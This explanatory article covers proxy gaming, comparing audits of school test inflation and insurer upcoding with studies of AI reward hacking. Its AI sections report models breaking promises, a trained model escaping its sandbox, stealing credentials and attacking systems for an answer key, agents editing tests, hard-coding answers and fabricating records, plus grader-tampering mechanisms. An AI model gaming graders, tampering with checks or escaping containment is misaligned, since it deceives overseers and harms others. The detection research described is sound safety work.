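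In a second experiment with higher stakes, the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. An early checkpoint broke the promise 40 percent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 24 percent if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For a late checkpoint, the figures were 87 and 9 percent, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

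The late checkpoint already broke promises at close to the 87 percent rate before reading any of the documents, so the documents didn't teach it to do so. It became honest when it believed honesty would earn reward. The shorter account of the study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), reports the same pattern in an evaluation where the model could falsify regulatory reports.

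The method also gave sensible results on models whose aims the researchers already knew. Redwood Research had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to reward hack, meaning to earn a high score without doing the intended task. It shifted toward the grader by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A version of Kimi K2.5 shifted much less, which matched Redwood's impression that it had learned reward hacking less thoroughly.

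The trend may not be universal. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may have been too short or too narrow, or o3's run may have been unusual. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested.

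### Training on flawed environments

Another 2026 experiment started with graders that the model could fool. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues trained a model the size of Anthropic's Claude Opus on 80 environments that Anthropic had used in real training and knew to be hackable. They wanted to approximate what might happen to a company that made no serious effort to prevent reward hacking.

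The resulting model, Hacker-Opus, went well beyond the tricks it had practiced. In simulated cybersecurity tests, it broke out of its isolated environment, stole credentials and attacked other organizations' systems to get an answer key. It was also willing to alter its own reward function, and it gave advice on building biological weapons when that would satisfy a grader. The checkpoint from before this training never made an unauthorized attack.

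Comparing two versions of the same model gives stronger evidence than comparing different models, which differ in many other ways. But all 80 environments were hackable, so the experiment doesn't show how much hacking in training it takes to change a model's behavior this much. According to ITmedia's 2026 article on Anthropic's safety measures, the company found reward hacking, broken tasks, configuration errors or similar problems in more than 10 percent of the environments it was using in April 2026. It had frozen changes to its environments for about a month to review them. Anthropic's released models did not show behavior as dangerous as that in the experiment.

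Hacker-Opus seemed well behaved when there was no obvious grader or no way to gain reward by misbehaving. Qi and colleagues found no sign that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or seek reward beyond the current task. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, it normally refused to help with a terrorist plot, but Anthropic could get it to comply by saying that it would be graded and making the grader clearly visible. This fits a motivation tied to reward better than a general loss of scruples. An ordinary safety test with no visible grader could therefore easily miss the problem.

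### Capability and disposition

Stronger optimizers do not always take more new routes. By late 2026, some of the most capable AI models were among the least likely to cheat. In a test by the security company Gray Swan, reported in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra engaged in reward hacking 0.8 percent of the time, while several less capable models did so more than 10 percent of the time.

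This is a good objection to any claim that capability alone determines behavior. The threshold formula assumes an optimizer that cares only about the proxy, and a real one may also care about the goal. If the school values each point of skill as much as m extra points of score, an hour of teaching is worth (1 + m)a to it, and the threshold becomes

E > bF / (b − (1 + m)a)

With m = 0.5, the school drills only if it has more than 24 hours, so a school with 20 hours teaches. With m = 1, it never drills, because an hour of teaching is worth as much to it as an hour of drill. Greater capability can make a route easier or more productive, but a school that cares enough about the goal may still not use it.

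That protection depends on how good the available routes are. If the school with m = 1 finds a drill that adds five points an hour after the same six hours of preparation, it will switch at 10 hours. A low rate of cheating on known flaws therefore doesn't guarantee a low rate when a more capable system finds a flaw that offers a much larger gain.

Training can also change a model's disposition. Hacker-Opus made no unauthorized attacks at first and began making them during training, without having to become much more capable. Training can presumably also remove such a disposition, and developers have worked hard to do this. Qi and colleagues recommend searching environments for flaws, monitoring what models do in training, and adding techniques that limit the harm from any hacking that still occurs.

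Tests of disposition have their own weakness, because a capable model may recognize that it is being tested. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) reports that, surprisingly, models that often reasoned about how they were being evaluated obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although one might have expected them to behave better when they suspected a test. Models that scored better in the test also tended to do better in real use. The low rates of late 2026 therefore probably reflect a real difference between models. However, OpenAI's automated auditors, which search for misbehavior by repeatedly changing a model's tasks and surroundings, have found models removing checks that blocked their progress and fabricating records to replace lost data.

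## Detection with a second measure: school tests and insurance claims

Scores keep rising after a school switches from teaching to drill, so a district can't detect the switch from scores alone. It also needs an audit measure, which measures the same goal but isn't affected by the new route. The district takes both measures before and after introducing the bonus, then compares the gains.

Take the school that split its 20 extra hours evenly between teaching and drill. Its score rose from 50 to 68. On a separate reading assessment, with different question formats and no money attached, its pupils would have gone from 50 to 60. Writing ΔP for the gain on the proxy and ΔA for the gain on the audit:

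bypass share = (ΔP − ΔA) / ΔP = (18 − 10) / 18 ≈ 44%

This calculation doesn't require knowing what the school did. Drill, leaked questions and altered answer sheets would all show up as the same 8 points. That helps a district that hasn't thought of the route, but it doesn't show which route to close. AI developers use the same design when they check a system's work with tests they didn't use in training.

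### What the comparison assumes

The 44 percent is correct only if the audit measures the same goal on the same scale, pupils try equally hard on both tests, and drilling for the main test doesn't help with the audit. Fairly small departures from these conditions change the figure a lot.

| Situation | Audit gain | Apparent bypass share |
|---|---|---|
| All the assumptions hold | 10 | 44% |
| The audit awards half a point for each point of skill | 5 | 72% |
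| Pupils try less hard at the second audit and lose 4 points | 6 | 67% |
| A quarter of the benefit of drill carries over to the audit | 12 | 33% |

Low effort doesn't distort the measured gain if it stays the same. Pupils who lose four points to boredom at both audits still show a gain of 10. Differences in scale are harder to handle, because two tests rarely use the same units. Researchers usually divide each gain by the standard deviation of pupils' scores, a measure of their spread. This makes the gains comparable, but a test with more random error has a wider spread, so it shows a smaller gain for the same learning.

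A district still needs the audit even if studies from before the bonus found the test valid. Ho and Polikoff (2025), in *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education*, credit Koretz and his colleague Laura Hamilton with showing that validity evidence from low-stakes conditions is not enough to justify using a test for accountability. In the bypass equation, the studies from before the bonus were all done at B₀.

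### Kentucky and Texas

American researchers can audit school test scores against an existing federal program, the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests samples of pupils. In the 1990s, each pupil answered only some of the questions, trained administrators ran the sessions instead of classroom teachers, and the program published no scores for individual schools. Teachers therefore had little to gain from drilling their classes for it.

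In RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores* (1998), Koretz and Sheila Barron examined how much of the large gains on Kentucky's state test represented real learning. Education Week (2008) reported that between 1992 and 1994, fourth-grade reading scores rose sharply on the state test but fell slightly on NAEP, even though Kentucky had designed its test to measure similar skills. If both sets of scores are taken at face value, none of the rise came from better reading.

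Teachers' own reports support this. *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996) describes a survey in which teachers reported both broad changes in instruction and focused test preparation. They attributed the early gains much more to preparation and familiarity with the test than to improved knowledge or skills.

Kentucky also shows how an audit can go wrong. Its NAEP reading average rose from 211.6 in 1994 to 217.5 in 1998. Over the same period, the share of pupils whom schools excluded from the NAEP sample because of disabilities or limited English grew from 3.9 to 8.9 percent, according to an analysis from NCES, the federal education statistics agency. If the additional excluded pupils would have scored 40 points below the rest, leaving them out accounts for about 2 points of the 5.9-point gain. The analysis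 checked the audit against the high-stakes state test, using pupils' results on that test to estimate the effect of the exclusions.

The evidence from Texas is more detailed. Pupils had to pass the state test, the TAAS, to graduate from high school, and the results affected staff evaluations and sometimes pay. Scores rose so fast that people spoke of a "Texas miracle." *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared four-year gains on the TAAS and NAEP, both in standard deviations.

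White fourth-graders gained 0.13 in reading on NAEP between 1994 and 1998, and 0.31 on the TAAS. If all the assumptions held, 58 percent of their TAAS gain came from something other than better reading. Black and Hispanic pupils together gained 0.15 on NAEP. Their TAAS gains are separate figures, the larger of which was 0.49. NAEP scores also rose about as much nationwide as in Texas, so the state's policies may have contributed little even to the real part of the gain.

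In fourth-grade mathematics, by contrast, NAEP gains in Texas ranged from 0.25 to 0.43 between 1992 and 1996, well above the national trend, and TAAS gains over a partly overlapping period were even larger. Here Texas schools seem to have resembled the half-and-half school, with both real learning and a good deal of score inflation. In eighth-grade mathematics, Texas pupils did only slightly better on NAEP than pupils elsewhere, despite very large gains on the TAAS.

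The inflation also distorted comparisons between groups. On NAEP, the average white fourth-grader in 1998 scored one standard deviation higher in reading than the average black fourth-grader, a slightly wider gap than in 1994. On the TAAS, the gap was about half that size and closing quickly, so an official who relied on the state test would have concluded that Texas was solving the problem.

Some of this narrowing could be a regime breakdown. If the strongest pupils were already near the maximum TAAS score, they had little room to improve while others caught up. Klein and colleagues found some evidence of such a ceiling. But a ceiling makes average gains smaller, so it can't explain why TAAS gains were so much larger than NAEP gains.

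A smaller study had made them suspicious. About 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools took the TAAS in 1997 and three other tests a few weeks later. Among individual pupils, the correlation between the TAAS mathematics score and another mathematics test was 0.46. Averaging over a school's pupils removes much of the random error, so correlations between school averages are usually higher. The correlation between the other mathematics test and a science test rose as expected, from 0.55 among pupils to 0.78 among schools. But the correlation between the TAAS mathematics score and the other mathematics test fell from 0.46 to 0.02. A school's TAAS average was therefore almost useless for predicting its average on the other test.

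We would expect that result if pupils within a school received similar drilling but some schools drilled more than others. However, the 20 schools weren't a representative sample, and Klein and colleagues were reluctant to draw conclusions from them. They also didn't establish what caused the statewide gap, but they considered narrow test preparation plausible because the state published each year's questions and the next year's looked much the same.

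Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* objected that larger gains on a test aligned with the state's curriculum were unsurprising. This dispute is about the goal, because if Texas wanted pupils to learn only its own curriculum, NAEP was partly measuring something else. But the state's claims were about reading and mathematics, and Klein and colleagues asked how different those subjects could be in Texas. Koretz said in an interview with Education Week (2008) that alignment doesn't prevent inflation, because teachers may still neglect other material that matters. Kentucky's test was built around state standards and still produced some of the worst inflation on record.

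### The same comparison across the country

More recent data cover nearly every state. In *Two Watches*, reardon, Ho and Min (2026) compared two-year changes on state tests and NAEP in reading and mathematics, mostly between 2009 and 2024. They left out the pandemic years and any period in which a state changed its test or passing scores, leaving 628 pairs of changes. Gains on state tests exceeded those on NAEP by an average of 0.045 standard deviations every two years. The Texas reading gap for white pupils was 0.18 over four years, or about twice as large per two-year period.

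Since 2015, the average two-year change has been 0.041 on state tests and −0.008 on NAEP. The formula gives a bypass share of 120 percent, which makes no sense as a share of a gain. When the audit score falls, it is better to report the difference itself, which is 0.049 here. Because pupils may also have learned more of what their state's test covers, reardon and colleagues treat this difference as a description rather than a pure measure of inflation.

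An audit can reveal little about a single state. NAEP tests only about 1,750 pupils per state in each grade and subject, and the typical error in its two-year change for one state is 0.046 standard deviations, almost as large as the average gap. An official who saw a gap of 0.05 in one state couldn't tell whether it came from inflation or an unlucky sample. Averaging over hundreds of comparisons makes the general pattern much clearer.

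An inflated state test can predict the true change on NAEP better than NAEP's own sample does, because state tests cover almost all pupils and so have little sampling error. If a state's gain on its own test was 0.10 above average, the method of reardon and colleagues predicts a NAEP gain only about 0.02 above average. The typical error of these predictions since 2015 was 0.025, and it fell to 0.022 when they used both tests. A district could correct its scores for a known bypass in a similar way. It would still need the audit from time to time, because the correction is based on past comparisons and would be wrong if schools started drilling much more.

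### Audit questions inside the real test

A separate audit is often unavailable. NAEP, for example, covers only three grades, and not every year. Koretz and Béguin (2010), in *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems*, propose putting audit questions into the high-stakes test itself. The same pupils then answer the audit and regular questions on the same day with the same motivation, and in some cases the test's designers can put both kinds of question on one scale.

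They describe two kinds of audit question. Content questions cover parts of the subject that the test usually leaves out. Style questions cover the usual material in an unfamiliar way. For example, a test may always show graphs of straight lines that slope upward and cross the vertical axis above zero, though nobody considers those details important. A style question could use a line that slopes downward.

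These questions, together with a separate test, can help distinguish the main ways of inflating a score. The table gives the simplest expected pattern for each.

| What the school does | Usual questions | Style audit questions | Content audit questions | Separate low-stakes test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaches the whole subject better | Up | Up | Up | Up |
| Reallocates time to tested topics | Up | Up | Flat or down | Depends on its topics |
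| Coaches pupils on question style | Up | Flat | Flat | Flat |
| Alters answer sheets | Up | Up | Up | Flat |

Of the last three, only reallocation reliably teaches pupils something, and it advances the goal if the tested topics matter more than the ones they replace. Coaching rarely advances the goal, and altering answer sheets never does.

The boundary between reallocation and coaching isn't always clear. Koretz and Béguin quote a preparation book that drills the rule that any two sides of a triangle must together be longer than the third. The rule is true and useful, but if the test uses it to represent all of plane geometry, pupils who learn only this rule will seem to know far more geometry than they do.

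Koretz, Jennings and colleagues ran the first three trials of such questions, on mathematics tests in three grades where researchers had already documented inflation. A gap between scores on the usual and audit questions isn't enough to show inflation, because the audit questions may be harder. The trials therefore looked at which pupils had larger gaps. *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* (2016) reports that the gap was related to factors that earlier research had connected with test preparation, such as school poverty and having scored just below the "Proficient" mark the year before. Schools have a strong reason to coach pupils close to that mark, because a few extra points move them over it.

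The audit questions worked as expected in many of the trials, but a number of results were null. The tests were already known to have inflated scores, so the null results suggest that some questions were poor detectors, and a null result doesn't prove that a district's scores are sound. Koretz and colleagues concluded that more research is needed on how to design audit questions. The questions would presumably also have to keep changing, because schools could drill students on any that became predictable.

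### Traces of cheating

Altering answer sheets can leave evidence in the answers. *Rotten Apples* (2003), by the economists Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt, looked for this evidence in Chicago's elementary schools. A teacher in a hurry may fill in the same block of correct answers on several pupils' sheets, so the sheets share an unlikely run of answers. Pupils may also get hard questions right while missing easy ones. A year later, the class's unusually large gain disappears because the pupils never learned the material. Combining such clues, Jacob and Levitt estimated that serious cheating occurred in at least 4 to 5 percent of classrooms each year.

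Honest classes can produce odd patterns too, so Jacob and Levitt's method needed a check. In 2002, Chicago retested more than 100 classrooms under tighter control. Scores fell sharply in the classrooms flagged for likely cheating, while classrooms with equally large gains but no suspicious answers kept their gains. The retest was an audit measure that cheating teachers couldn't tamper with, and it showed that the clues could distinguish cheating from excellent teaching.

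Stanford Graduate School of Education describes research on New York exams with a passing score of 65. Pupils were 5 times as likely to get exactly 65 as 64 in English, and 14 times as likely in history. No ordinary distribution of knowledge would produce such a jump at one point, so teachers probably raised scores that had fallen just short.

This kind of evidence works only when people cheat in a recognizable way. Staff who added eight marks to every answer sheet would shift the whole distribution and create no jump at 65. Coaching leaves even less trace, because pupils who have drilled the format still choose their own answers, which may differ from one pupil to the next. A lack of such traces can therefore rule out clumsy tampering but not inflation in general.

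### Is lax security the real cause?

The education researcher Richard Phelps accepts that score inflation is real and common but disputes the usual explanation, that high stakes cause it. In the late 1980s, John Cannell's "Lake Wobegon" reports, named after a fictional town where all the children are above average, suggested that educators were widely manipulating tests. Phelps (2010), in *The Source of Lake Wobegon [updated]*, complains that later researchers cite these reports as evidence that high stakes cause inflation, when Cannell's evidence concerned cheating and lax security.

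*Dan Koretz's Big Con*, in Nonpartisan Education Review, also disputes Koretz's history. Koretz described the stakes of the late 1980s as trivial compared with later ones, but more than twenty states had graduation exams then, and pupils who failed them received no diploma. If stakes were already high for many pupils, the simple account that score inflation grew as stakes rose is less convincing.

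Comparisons with NAEP can't distinguish cheating from coaching, because either would raise TAAS scores without changing NAEP scores. In Texas, teachers gave the TAAS to their own pupils, while trained administrators gave NAEP. Klein and colleagues mention documented cases of cheating in Texas.

The audit questions inside the test offer better evidence. Staff who alter answer sheets, or who see the paper in advance and give out the answers, can raise scores on the audit questions as well as the usual ones. A gap between the two on the same paper is therefore easier to explain by coaching or reallocation than by cheating. Kentucky's teachers also attributed much of their early gains to preparation and familiarity, neither of which requires a breach of test security.

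Stakes and security may both explain the score inflation, since lax security makes tampering possible and a bonus gives staff a reason to tamper. A district that blamed all its inflation on lax security would probably leave much of it in place, because tighter security doesn't stop teachers from drilling students for the test.

Phelps also considers low-stakes tests unreliable, since pupils have no reason to try hard. Klein and colleagues reply that any loss of effort on NAEP should stay fairly constant, so it wouldn't bias changes over time. Koretz and Béguin agree that motivation matters less for trends than for comparisons at one time, but still consider it a possible problem. The large sampling errors in *Two Watches* support a version of Phelps's complaint, at least for single states. But random error doesn't favor either test, so it can't explain why state tests have shown larger gains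 on average.

### Comparing insurers without an audit measure

Sometimes there is no second measure of the goal. In the United States, private insurers in the public Medicare program tell the government which illnesses their patients have, and the government pays more for sicker patients. The payment is supposed to cover the cost of care. An insurer can raise its payment by reporting illnesses that its patients don't have, an illegal practice called upcoding. *Who's Gaming the System?* (Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues, 2024) puts the cost to taxpayers at more than $12 billion a year.

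The proxy here is the share of patients an insurer reports as having a condition such as diabetes, and the goal is for that share to be accurate. A high reported share isn't suspicious in itself, since the insurer may have sicker patients. Looking for outliers doesn't help much either, because upcoding may be common or may change each insurer's figures only slightly.

Chang and colleagues instead model what an insurer wants. Let d* be the true share of its patients with diabetes and d the share it reports. The insurer chooses d to maximize

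R(d) − λ × c(d − d*)

R is the payment, c is the cost of exaggerating, and λ is what they call the gaming deterrence parameter. An insurer with a low λ is little deterred by the cost and exaggerates more. All insurers face the same R and c and differ only in λ and in their patients. In the simplest case, R(d) = d and c(x) = x², and the best choice is

d = d* + 1/(2λ)

The government wants to know λ, but it observes only the reported rate d, not the true rate d*. Suppose an insurer reports 10 percent. Its true rate could be 5 percent with λ = 10, or 9 percent with λ = 50. From the report, the government can infer only a lower limit on λ. If no patients had diabetes, λ would be 1/(2 × 0.10) = 5, and any real cases would make it higher. Chang and colleagues prove that nobody can narrow the range further without additional assumptions.

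Their example with two insurers shows why investigating the insurers with the lowest limits first can fail. The last two rows of the table below apply the same formula to each insurer with the other's patients.

| | Insurer 1 | Insurer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True diabetes rate | 5% | 12% |
| Deterrence λ | 10 | 30 |
| Reported rate | 10% | 13.7% |
| Lower limit on λ | 5 | 3.66 |
| Rate it would report for Insurer 1's patients | 10% | 6.7% |
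| Rate it would report for Insurer 2's patients | 17% | 13.7% |

Insurer 1 is the worse offender because it reports twice its true rate. But Insurer 2's limit is lower, because its patients are sicker and its reported rate is higher. A government that used the limit to decide which company to investigate would therefore choose Insurer 2 instead of Insurer 1.

Comparing the insurers gives the correct ranking when both have the same patients. Insurer 1 would report more diabetes than Insurer 2 in either group. Chang and colleagues prove that, in their model, one insurer reports a higher rate than another for the same patients exactly when its λ is lower. The government can therefore rank insurers without learning any of their λs. In the bypass equation, V is the same for both insurers, so any difference in P must come from B.

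The government can't observe two insurers coding the same patient, so it would have to estimate what another insurer would have reported. It could match patients of similar age, medical history and other recorded characteristics, or train a statistical model to predict each insurer's reports. This is the same problem as estimating the effect of a medical treatment, with the insurer in place of the treatment. Either method requires that the records include everything that affects both which insurer people have and how ill they are, and that every insurer has some chance of enrolling each kind of patient.

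Chang and colleagues first tested the approach on simulated data, where they knew which insurers gamed most. Each dataset had 20 insurers with 500 patients each. When patients differed strongly between insurers, auditing the 7 insurers that one of their causal methods ranked most suspicious caught 86 percent of the 5 worst offenders on average. A method that looks for unusual data caught 52 percent, and choosing 7 insurers at random would catch 35 percent. Ranking insurers by reported rates alone did worse than chance when patients differed most between insurers, because the insurers that gamed most in these simulations had healthier patients.

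The causal method lost its advantage when all insurers had similar patients, and looking for unusual data then worked slightly better. This is consistent with the causal method's logic, since adjusting for differences between patients can't help when there are none. But the simulations satisfied every assumption of the causal method, and real data may not.

The test on real data was much weaker. Private insurers' claims aren't widely available, so Chang and colleagues used records of 37,893 people whose care Medicare paid for directly. They treated each state as a single insurer and compared how often doctors and hospitals in different states diagnosed diabetes in 2019, adjusting for patients' demographics and their 2018 diagnoses. States that ranked higher for gaming tended to have more for-profit providers, which researchers already suspected of upcoding. The strongest correlation was 0.294,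 with the share of for-profit outpatient therapy providers.

That correlation had a p-value of 0.036, but Chang and colleagues had compared their ranking with 104 statistics about the states. Even if none of the 104 were really related to the ranking, we would expect about 5 to have p-values below 0.05. Of the five strongest positive correlations, only the Medicare one was below 0.05. The Medicare result fits the theory, but it would be weak evidence even if the states were a good substitute for insurers.

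Matching patients by their earlier diagnoses also assumes that those diagnoses were accurate. If an insurer exaggerated its patients' illnesses last year too, they look sicker on paper than they are. The method will then compare them with patients elsewhere who really are that sick, which hides some of the exaggeration.

Good care can also look like gaming in the ranking. An insurer that pays for more blood tests will find diabetes that others miss, so it will report more real cases among the same patients. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that their model attributes every such difference to gaming, and they recommend trying the method alongside existing audits before acting on its results. Checking medical records would show whether test results supported the extra diagnoses.

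Finally, the method can't detect gaming that all insurers do equally. If every insurer had λ = 10, each would overstate its diabetes rate by 5 percentage points, and swapping patients between them would reveal no difference. The government might conclude that nobody was cheating. To detect the overstatement, it would need an outside measure, such as new examinations of a random sample of patients.

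### Economic growth seen from space

Official economic statistics are a proxy that governments report and benefit from. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (2022), the economist Luis Martínez checked them against satellite measurements of light at night. Growing economies tend to produce more light, and a statistics office can't change the satellite readings by altering its own figures.

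Because light is a rough measure of output, Martínez compared how much economic growth different governments reported for the same increase in light, rather than subtracting one growth rate from the other. Governments that were more authoritarian reported more growth, and he estimated that autocracies exaggerate yearly growth by as much as 35 percent. On that estimate, an autocracy whose economy actually grew by 2 percent could report 2.7 percent.

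The comparison assumes that a given amount of real growth produces the same extra light under both kinds of government. An autocracy that favored industries using little light at night would appear to overstate its growth even if its figures were correct. Martínez tested several such explanations and found that they didn't account for the pattern. But the expected relation between light and growth comes from reported figures, so the comparison can't detect exaggeration common to democracies and autocracies.

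## Detection by closing a route: AI systems and their graders

The audits of schools, insurers and governments all compared the proxy with a second measure, such as another test or a satellite reading. An investigator without a second measure can still experiment on the proxy itself. They can close a suspected route and check whether the score falls, or make honest success impossible and check whether the score rises anyway. Both experiments are easiest to run on AI systems.

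### What each experiment can prove

The school that spent all 20 extra hours on drill raised its score to 78 while its pupils' skill stayed at 50. If the district now gives the same pupils an equally hard paper with unfamiliar question formats, the drill no longer helps and the score drops to 50. The 28-point fall is what drill had contributed. In the bypass equation, V is the same on both papers, so the scores differ by h(B) − h(B₀). The new paper doesn't have to be a good reading test for this purpose, as long as only the formats have changed.

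The result depends on when the district closes the route. If it announces the new formats before the school plans its hours, the school will teach instead of drilling and score 70, only 8 points lower than with drill, although drill had contributed 28. Regrading finished work measures how much the route contributed, while closing the route beforehand measures how much the optimizer loses once it has adapted.

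For the other experiment, the district could add ten four-option questions with a wrong answer in the key. Pupils who read well would choose the right answer and get no point, and those who guess would match the key about a quarter of the time. If a school's pupils match it nine times in ten, somebody has probably seen the key or altered the answer sheets, and the district can conclude this without knowing which.

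These questions can't detect drill, however, because practicing a format doesn't help anyone pick a wrong answer. They also don't show how many of the school's ordinary points were false. Success on an impossible task proves that a route exists and that the optimizer will use it when honest work can't succeed, but the optimizer may behave differently on tasks where honest work can succeed.

Closing a route shows how much it was raising the score, but someone has to suspect the route first. If the score doesn't move when the district changes the test formats, drilling on the old formats wasn't raising it, but altered answer sheets still could be. Closing one route may also push the optimizer into another. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) reports evidence that models may cheat more severely when they get stuck or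 lose an easier path.

### A lenient grader and a strict one

Coding models usually earn reward in training when their programs pass a set of tests. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained models against a lenient grader with known weaknesses and used a second, strict grader to find out which passes were real. The lenient grader ran the tests with a standard tool that also loaded files the model had written, so the model's code could interfere with the grading. The strict grader ran the finished program in isolation on the same inputs and compared its answers with the expected ones as plain text.

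The study looked for three known mechanisms, all of which the strict grader blocks. One ends the tests before they record a failure, another defeats the comparison with the expected answer, and the third alters the report of the results. A submission counts as a confirmed hack only if it contains one of these mechanisms, passes the lenient grader and fails the strict one.

| Known mechanism in the code | Lenient grader | Strict grader | Likely explanation |
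|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Pass | Fail | Confirmed hack |
| Yes | Pass | Pass | The solution was correct anyway |
| Yes | Fail | Fail | The hack didn't work |
| No | Pass | Fail | An unknown route, or an unfair rejection by the strict grader |
| No | Pass | Pass | Honest work, or a route that fools both graders |

Searching only for suspicious code would count programs whose tampering never runs or makes no difference. Comparing only the two graders' results would count programs that the strict grader rejects for an unrelated reason, perhaps how they format an answer. Requiring all three conditions rules out most of these errors. A program could still be miscounted if it contains tampering code that never runs and the strict grader also rejects it for an unrelated reason, but both would have to happen in the same program.

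*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared several ways of detecting hacks by coding agents. A language model judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and tests that the agents hadn't seen added very little. A genuine attempt with an ordinary bug can also fail unseen tests, which helps explain why they added so little.

Hu and colleagues trained four open-weight models for 500 steps on hard programming problems. They rewarded the models for passing the lenient grader and used the strict one only for auditing. In one version, the models' instructions described the three mechanisms. The pass rate on the lenient grader rose during training while the rate on the strict one stayed near zero, so almost none of the gain came from better programming. Instructions that prohibited hacking delayed and reduced it but didn't prevent it.

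In the other version, the models had learned about the mechanisms from invented documents, and their instructions didn't mention hacking. The lenient pass rate still rose above the strict one for all four models, and the known mechanisms accounted for most of the gap.

Some passes on the strict grader were also false. For the two Qwen models in the study, these came mainly from hard-coding, in which a program stores the expected answers instead of computing them. The strict grader closed three other routes but left this one open, because it used the same test inputs as the lenient grader and so couldn't distinguish a stored answer from a computed one.

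### Routes that others copy

An optimizer can learn a route from examples instead of discovering it. Hu and colleagues showed untrained models programs that one of the hacking models had written for other problems. With ten examples, 84.9 percent of Claude Opus 4.7's submissions were confirmed hacks, compared with 0.4 percent of GPT-5.5's. Most open-weight models also stayed near zero, but some may have been unable to recognize or carry out the hack.

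GPT-5.5 was less resistant when it could revise its work. In runs where its first program failed and it received the error messages, it went on to hack up to about 30 percent of the time, depending on the examples it had seen. Testing only first attempts would have missed these hacks.

Copying removes most of the preparation that otherwise keeps a route closed, in the same way as ten schools sharing one collection of old papers. Hu and colleagues also worked out when a hack spreads along a chain of agents, each of which learns from the passing programs of the one before. Suppose a small fraction x of the shared programs are hacks and each agent sees k of them. The chance that it sees a hack is about kx. Let θ be the chance that it then copies the hack successfully, and u the chance that it solves a problem honestly when it sees no hacks. The fraction of hacks among the next set of passing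 programs is then about (kθ/u)x, so hacks spread if

kθ / u > 1

With k = 5 and θ = 0.1, if agents solve 80 percent of problems honestly, the ratio is about 0.63 and hacks become rarer. If they solve only 40 percent, the ratio is 1.25 and hacks become more common. The ability to solve problems honestly therefore protects the group by supplying good examples. The formula treats θ and u as fixed, but they may change in real chains. In one chain of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents working on hard problems, hacks became more frequent, and the code comments justifying them became more persuasive.

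Separate models that reviewed each program blocked most hacks but also rejected some genuine solutions. Most of these reviewers let more hacks through when they could see that the lenient grader had passed the program, so an audit is less useful if the auditor trusts the measure it is supposed to check.

### Changing the test values

Hard-coded answers passed both graders because both used the same inputs. If the grader changes the inputs, a program that stores answers fails, while one that computes them still passes.

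*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) uses this method in a benchmark of 69 long programming tasks. In some tasks, an agent must update software to match each new version of a published standard. The official tests for such standards are often public, so a model may have memorized their answers. The benchmark therefore also grades agents on altered copies of the tests. For the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, it changes account balances and limits on computation, so that the tests have correct answers the agent has never seen.

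Suppose a program passes 95 percent of the public tests but only 60 percent of equally hard altered tests. Prior access to the answers then accounts for about 35 points, whether the model saw them in training or found them in a file during the task. This estimate is wrong if the altered tests are harder. The method also can't catch a program that tampers with the report, because it passes regardless of the values in the tests.

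Memorization can also make a program look fast. In another group of tasks, agents had to speed up existing software, and an early version of the grader timed the program on inputs the program had already processed. A program that stored its earlier results made one encryption function appear 194 times faster, compared with 38 times for the benchmark's own solution. The grader now changes the inputs on every timed run.

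Zeng and colleagues found this weakness by attacking their own graders during development. In one task, a program that simply read the expected answers passed 62 of 133 cases. Whenever an attack succeeded, they added a check and tested it against both the attack and a correct solution. This is a good way to close routes before a model finds them, but it covers only the attacks that people think of. Zeng and colleagues accept that some graders may still miss a fault or reject correct work.

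### Making honest success impossible

ImpossibleBench (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) applies the other experiment to coding models. Its tests contradict the instructions, so a program that follows the instructions fails, and any pass is evidence of a shortcut. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (Gomez, 2026) reports that leading models exploited these tasks up to 76 percent of the time and that stronger models generally cheated more.

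However, a contradiction can look like a mistake, and an agent that repairs a broken test and tells the user may be doing what the user would want. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety, therefore avoids obviously impossible tasks and makes success appear achievable. Counting passes on impossible tasks doesn't distinguish open repairs from secret ones, so somebody also has to read what the agent told the user.

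Gomez's own study uses a milder obstacle. Its nine programming problems are solvable, but their graders reject some valid solutions or contain wrong test data, so an agent can do the work correctly and still fail. Eight models attempted each problem five times and hacked in 85 of the 360 runs, or 23.6 percent. On nine other problems with sound graders, hacking was close to zero. This contrast suggests that most of these agents hacked because the faulty graders kept them from passing, rather than because the programming was difficult.

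Gomez left out six other models because they hacked too rarely in screening, in less than 8 percent of runs, so the 23.6 percent figure isn't an average for current models. The rate also depended heavily on the problem, from 2.5 percent on one to 77.5 percent on another.

### Why tampering and failure need separate counts

If a grader is faulty, an agent may write a correct program, see the grader reject it, and edit the test file so that the program passes. A count of wrong answers would miss that the agent changes its own tests, because the program works. Gomez counts any edit to the test files as hacking, even if the program is correct, and measures correctness separately.

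Suppose that in 100 runs, 20 agents edit the tests, and 12 of those have also solved the problem. Another 30 agents leave the tests alone and fail honestly. Counting wrong programs gives 38, including the 30 honest failures. Counting only false passes gives 8 and misses the 12 agents that tampered but had solved the problem. Neither count measures the tampering rate, which is 20 percent. The half-and-half school presented the same difficulty, because its pupils had really learned something although part of its score was false.

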